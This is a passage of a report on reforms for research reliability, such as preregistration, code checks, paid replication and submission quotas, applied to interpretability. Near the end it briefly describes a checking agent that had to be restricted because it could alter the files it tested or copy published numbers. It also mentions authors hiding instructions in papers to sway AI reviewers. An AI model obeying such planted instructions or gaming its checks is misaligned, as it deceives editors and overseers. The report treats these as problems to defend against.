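The comparison did not match the two groups of studies by topic. Researchers may choose registered reports for risky ideas, or for repeating findings they already doubt, and such studies would fail more often under any publishing system. But the 96% success rate is suspicious even without a comparison. If studies have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, only 80% of them will succeed even when every hypothesis is true. To reach 96% without any selection of results, psychologists would need nearly perfect hypotheses and much larger samples than usual.

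A matched comparison gave a less encouraging result for ordinary preregistration. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) paired 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar, apparently non-preregistered studies from the same years. They expected fewer positive results and smaller effects in the preregistered group but found neither. The preregistered studies did tend to have larger samples, and the researchers who ran them more often calculated in advance how many participants they needed.

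This is compatible with Scheel and colleagues' result, because van den Akker and colleagues left out registered reports. The journal's promise to publish regardless of the results may matter more than the public plan. Or matching may have removed a difference in topics that had exaggerated the earlier result. It is hard to choose between these explanations without a matched study of registered reports that counts positive results in the same way.

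Researchers also depart from their preregistered plans. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports on a study of brain-wave research, which found that only 15 of 92 published papers with a preregistered plan had followed it fully. Peter Clayson, who led the study, blames lack of time more than dishonesty and suggests that journals assign reviewers to compare the paper with the plan. Without that comparison, preregistration can't do much to limit selective reporting.

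Registered reports seem to be good papers. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports much higher for rigour than 57 ordinary papers on similar topics, and about equal for novelty and creativity. One of the study's leaders, quoted in the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor*, called this preliminary evidence, short of a randomized trial. Randomized trials of a related policy have begun in the Center for Open Science's *The Registered Revisions Project*, where each participating journal runs its own.

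### Preregistering exploratory work

Much of interpretability is exploratory, and a researcher who examines a network to see what is there has no hypothesis to preregister. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) raised the same objection for medical AI, arguing that copying epidemiology's rules directly would be impractical because model development is inherently exploratory. It suggested instead releasing new data regularly or changing which data researchers use for testing.

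Interpretability researchers could still explore freely and then register what their explanation predicts. For example, a researcher who believed that GPT-2 small completes the Mary-and-John sentence by removing repeated names could have registered that the model would lose its preference for the right name when both names occur twice. The experiment would have contradicted that prediction, and the researcher could not have quietly left the result out.

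A public plan is less convincing in interpretability than in medicine, though. A heart trial has no results when researchers register it, but anyone can run a test on GPT-2 small in seconds and then register a "prediction". Registration would be more convincing if researchers could not see the results first. The test could use prompts that someone else keeps secret, or a model that its developer has not yet released. Lan and colleagues note that the benchmark *MIB* already has leaderboards with private test data, which give some of the same protection.

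In results-blind review, researchers finish the study as usual, but reviewers first see the paper without its results and decide whether the question and methods deserve publication. *Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023) recommends this for research on search engines and similar systems. It would suit interpretability better than registered reports because it needs no advance plan, and waiting months for approval of an experiment that takes an afternoon is hard to justify. An author could still try 50 layers and write up only the one that worked, although reviewers would no longer reward this.

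Computer scientists have tried preregistration. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) cites preregistration workshops at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021, and *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023) describes a journal on recommender systems that accepts both preregistered studies and reproductions of earlier work. Mahale's preregistered study of circuit discovery is still unusual in interpretability.

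### Compulsory deposit and code checks

Other reforms aim to let outsiders check a result. Structural biologists generally have to deposit a new protein structure in the Protein Data Bank before a journal will publish it. The archive's quality measures let others see which structures needed more work. Hill and Stein's study, which depended on those measures, found that biologists still rushed despite having to deposit their structures.

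Economics and political science have moved furthest towards requiring researchers to share data and code. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) looked for the data behind 600 papers published between 2009 and 2018 and obtained it for 146, or 24%. The rate was 54% in political science and 39% in economics, compared with 14.5% in the other fields combined.

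They then tried to reproduce the papers whose data they could obtain or reconstruct. About two thirds of the papers in economics and political science reproduced precisely, compared with 38% in the other fields. The University of Stirling's *Landmark study shows data sharing key to reproducibility* suggests this may be because journals in these two fields more often require authors to share data and code or submit to a reproducibility check, in which someone reruns the analysis before the paper appears.

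Miske and colleagues also found higher reproducibility at journals that required data sharing, but they did not randomly assign journals to different rules. The difference may instead arise because economists write more code or use public datasets that are easier to share. There is still good reason to expect a rule requiring code sharing to have some effect, because others would no longer have to guess what the authors did. When Miske and colleagues had the data but not the code, 43% of papers reproduced precisely, compared with about three quarters when they had both.

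Sharing data and code does not always make results easy to reproduce. Of the papers with both, 63% reproduced with little effort beyond running the code, while the rest needed more work or failed. A check before publication would catch such problems while the authors still remember how their code works.

Interpretability researchers often publish their code, as Wang and colleagues and Chughtai and colleagues did, but largely by custom. A rule could require them to deposit the exact model version, prompts, random seeds and components tested, along with the activations they substitute outside a circuit, since the choice of activations can change the circuit's faithfulness score. Lan and colleagues also want claims in a standard format that a program could read and recompute. These requirements would take little extra effort for work on public models, but would be much harder to apply to AI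 companies' research on their own unreleased models, because outsiders don't have the access needed to rerun the experiments.

### Reporting standards and checklists

A reporting standard lists what authors must tell their readers. In 2001, biologists published one called MIAME (Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment) for research with chips that measure the activity of many genes at once. Lan and colleagues cite it as a precedent because it specified what others would need to interpret, repeat and compare such experiments. They don't show that it made the findings more reliable, and complete reporting doesn't fix a badly designed experiment.

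Authors may also ignore standards that nobody enforces. Clayson previously examined 150 papers published between 2011 and 2017 on the brain's electrical responses. On average, they contained only 63% of the information the field's guidelines recommended.

Machine-learning conferences use checklists that cover matters such as statistical significance and whether others can reproduce the main results. Authors fill these in themselves, and *The Story is Not the Science* notes that reviewers often lack the time or resources to run the code. A completed checklist therefore records what the authors believe they did. The *Science* family of journals has required a checklist for life-science papers since 2019, and STM's *Driving data sharing at the Science family journals* reports that many authors find it time-consuming.

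A checklist for interpretability could include the specific checks that Lan and colleagues suggest: testing every method on a null baseline, trying several sets of prompts, and training a sparse autoencoder more than once to see whether the same units appear. A reviewer from another part of machine learning might not know to request them. Authors could still answer "not applicable", but they would have to say so openly, and an editor could ask why.

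### Paying people to replicate

Replication usually brings researchers little credit, so some funders pay for it directly. SCORE, an American programme that tested claims from the social sciences, shows how much organization replication takes. According to *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, the programme selected 1,500 eligible papers, started replications for 198 and completed them for 164. Other researchers reviewed each replication plan in advance. The programme chose the original papers at random, but which replications it finished also depended on who had the time, skills and equipment.

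Second Look Research is a much smaller counterpart for AI safety and interpretability. In the summer of 2026, it ran a fellowship whose participants repeated published AI safety experiments. They often had to work with incomplete code or settings that differed from those in the paper. Some of their most interesting results came from trying old experiments on newer models. For example, Google's findings about monitoring a model's written reasoning also held for GPT-5.5, a considerably more capable model than those Google had tested.

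The group now wants to do this routinely. When a company releases a new model, an undergraduate would run several chosen experiments overnight and check the results, and a more experienced colleague would read the write-up before publication. Second Look Research estimates the cost at $0 to $5,000 per paper, with occasional exceptions. It planned a pilot for the autumn of 2026 with one part-time undergraduate and a small computing budget.

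Rerunning 100 papers at $5,000 each would cost $500,000, about as much as solving four protein structures. This figure excludes most of the work, because the group plans to focus on papers it has already replicated, whose code is complete and known to give sensible numbers. Someone has to replicate each paper first, and the fellows found that writing up results could take longer than the programming.

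This plan addresses a problem that SCORE did not face. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a finding about one model may not hold for the next, whereas a social scientist can reasonably hope that a finding from 2015 still applies to people in 2026. An open tracker of which safety results still hold would be useful, especially because companies' own reports on new models omit some inexpensive tests.

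But Second Look Research can't show how reliable interpretability is overall. It selects papers for their influence and practicality, and many of its examples concern how models behave or reason in writing, which researchers can study without looking inside the models. An outside group can't run experiments on the internal activations of a company's model unless the company cooperates. Newer models may also have learned about a famous experiment from their training data, which can change how they respond to it.

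Organized replication is the most direct way to find out which claims fail, but it may not make researchers more careful. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, careless laboratories continued to spread even when half of all studies were replications. A programme that checks a dozen well-known papers a year would probably change behaviour even less, unless employers and funders began to care about the results.

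### Limits on how much people submit

If too many quick papers are the problem, a journal can limit how many each person submits. Such limits usually count a paper in full against each of its authors. Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, objects that this treats a solo paper and a large collaboration the same, even though the collaboration requires much less reviewing per author.

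*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) has adopted Shah's alternative, a "harmonic" quota. Each author has an annual budget, and a submission uses less of it when the paper has more coauthors. An author can submit two papers a year if all are solo, or nine if each has nine authors.

Suppose nine researchers could each submit two papers a year under the usual rule. They could submit 18 solo papers but only two written by all nine together. Under TMLR's rule, they could submit 18 solo papers or nine joint ones, so the limit discourages collaboration less. TMLR also doubles the limit for people who review or edit for it, which gives prolific authors a reason to share the reviewing work their papers create. Some might qualify by submitting AI-written reviews, which would defeat the purpose.

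ICLR's policies for 2027 allow each author only one submission on which no author qualifies as a reviewer. About 20% of its 2026 submissions had no qualified author, and only about 15% of those were single-author papers, so a limit on single-author papers alone would have missed most of them.

A submission limit can also depend on quality. The public administration journal JPART allows three submissions a year, but an author whose first two are both rejected without review can't send a third.

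These policies are too new for anyone to know whether they improve research. Tiokhin and colleagues' simulation gives some reason for optimism, since researchers in it ran fewer and better studies when each study was harder to start. But quotas might do little for the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop. They would stop the person who was first author on six papers in 2026, if those were solo papers, but not the many people who submitted one weak paper each. TMLR covers machine learning in general, but its quota matters to interpretability because the journal has published major surveys of the field, including those by Sharkey and colleagues and by Bereska and Gavves.

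### Naming the authors of rejected papers

Arditi and colleagues propose using reputation instead of a numerical limit to discourage bad submissions. Most conferences reveal authors' names only for accepted papers, so a bad submission has almost no consequences for its authors. Arditi and colleagues would have conferences publish every submission with its authors' names after review. They also suggest publishing the results of automated checks, such as flags for references that may not exist.

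When they asked researchers whose abstracts looked heavily AI-generated for permission to show the abstracts as examples, nearly all refused. This is evidence that authors would care.

ICLR already names all its authors, including those who withdraw their papers, but this seems to have only a limited deterrent effect. A fifth of its 2026 submissions still had no author qualified to review. Submissions might have grown even faster without the policy, but nobody can tell from ICLR alone. One commenter on Arditi and colleagues' post doubted that most of the new authors care much about reputation. Someone who wants a single paper for a job application may never submit another.

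The proposal could also discourage people from submitting good work. Reviewers reject many sound papers, and a student with an unusual idea or a negative result may have more to lose from a public rejection than someone unknown in the field who submits six AI-written papers. ICLR responds that authors should be willing to stand behind their work whatever the reviewers decide. That seems fair for a finished conference paper, but less clearly so for a workshop that invites unfinished work.

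### A shared record of criticism and replication

Peer review usually ends when a paper is published, but many problems come to light later. Lan and colleagues give an example in which a researcher, writing in a forum comment, tested the Mary-and-John circuit with causal scrubbing. This demanding method replaces activations wherever the proposed explanation implies that doing so should make no difference. The circuit recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference, much less than its faithfulness score had suggested. The researcher was unsure how to interpret the numbers, and people who read only the paper would not have seen them.

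Lan and colleagues want a platform for "continuous reviewing", where researchers could post replications, failed experiments, criticisms and half-finished results. Others could continue the work or comment on a single graph. Guidelines would have their own pages, where people could debate them and link to evidence.

The platform would also record what each claim depends on. Suppose a paper concludes that a unit represents deception, partly because an automated rating called the unit interpretable. Heap and colleagues later showed that such ratings can be similar for trained and random models, so the platform could mark the conclusion as doubtful and alert everyone who follows it. At present, readers have to notice such connections themselves.

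Lan and colleagues respond to several objections, including that interpretability is too young for standards, which might discourage new methods. They agree that exploration should come first in a new field, but think researchers now have enough experience to begin setting standards and that the literature will be harder to organize once it is larger and more varied. They want minimal guidelines that anyone can challenge, and warn that passing a checklist doesn't prove quality.

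Another objection to guidelines is that methods change too quickly. Proponents reply that activation patching, steering and the search for circuits will probably last, much as good programming habits have outlived particular software. This is only partly convincing, because sparse autoencoders went from a promising new method to a standard one with disappointing results within about two years, and genetics had trouble when researchers adopted a method that the field's rules did not cover. Editable guidelines would help, but only if someone keeps them up to date.

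The most serious difficulty is motivation, because, as Lan and colleagues concede, checking small parts of other people's papers takes time and brings little prestige. They hope researchers will build public portfolios of reviews and replications, as programmers do with code, and receive credit for partial contributions. But a portfolio is valuable only if employers look at it. Lan and colleagues had not yet recruited users or tested the platform, so its effect on research quality is unknown.

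The Center for Open Science began a similar experiment in 2025. Its *Strengthening the Foundations for Trustworthy, Open Research* describes *Lifecycle Journal*, where researchers can share their work and receive evaluations at every stage from planning to results. Interpretability researchers already do some of this informally on forums. A central record would preserve their comments, but it would not by itself make more people willing to check dull, little-read papers.

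### AI agents that rerun the code

AI agents such as the automated checker in *The Story is Not the Science* could take over some of this work. Human judges in that study averaged 2.2 hours per project. At that rate, checking all 801 submissions to the 2026 workshop would take about 1,760 hours, more than a workshop can ask of volunteers.

Running the code seems essential. When the researchers gave the agent only the written report, or let it read the code without running it, its average agreement with the human judges fell from over 80% to about 45%. These limited versions failed too many projects. The AI-written reviews at the workshop erred in the other direction, rating AI-written papers more generously than human reviewers did. A chatbot that judges only a paper's text can therefore be too harsh or too lenient to be much use to an editor.

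The agent also needed supervision. Early versions risked altering the files they were supposed to test, so the researchers restricted the agent's access. They hid the original report during the replication so that the agent could not copy the published numbers. They then had a separate agent compare the results. Authors may try to deceive such systems, and some have already hidden instructions in their papers to persuade AI reviewers to give higher scores.

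Predicting which claims will fail, without testing them, would be even quicker. The Center for Open Science has held a competition in which teams build automated systems that estimate the probability that a social-science claim will replicate. Each estimate's score is the square of its distance from the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower scores are better, and a system that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. None of the ten teams in the first round beat 0.25, but all 15 in the second round did, after receiving the outcomes of the first round's 132 claims to learn from. The organizers want scores consistently below 0.20 before they consider such predictions a workable way to evaluate research.

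Interpretability has no comparable collection of replication results on which to train a predictor. Paid replication and a shared record of failures would help create one. Until then, agents that rerun experiments are a better choice than a predictor, with a person to judge whether a failure matters.

### The reforms compared

The ratings below concern whether a reform makes research more reliable, which is harder to show than whether people have adopted it.

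| Reform | Failure it targets | Strength of evidence | Current use in interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | Choosing hypotheses or analyses after seeing the results | Mixed: far fewer positive heart trials, but no drop in matched psychology studies | Rare |
| Registered reports and results-blind review | Authors and journals favouring positive results | Moderate for registered reports, though the main comparison was unmatched | Little or none; preregistration workshops in wider machine learning |
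| Compulsory deposit and code checks | Results that outsiders can't rerun | Moderate for reproduction, weak for replication | Code sharing is common but mostly voluntary |
| Reporting standards and checklists | Missing details and controls | Weak, especially without enforcement | General conference checklists; proposals for specific ones |
| Paid replication | Findings that nobody checks | Strong for detecting failures, weak for preventing them | Second Look Research, on a small scale |
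| Author quotas | Large numbers of quick papers | Simulations only | TMLR's quota and ICLR's limit for 2027 |
| Naming authors of rejected papers | Careless submissions | Very weak | ICLR's policy; a proposal from the workshop's chairs |
| Continuous review | Lost criticisms and negative results | Untested | Informal on forums; platform proposed |
| AI agents that rerun code | Errors that reviewers can't see in the paper | Promising, from one study of 30 projects | Research prototype |
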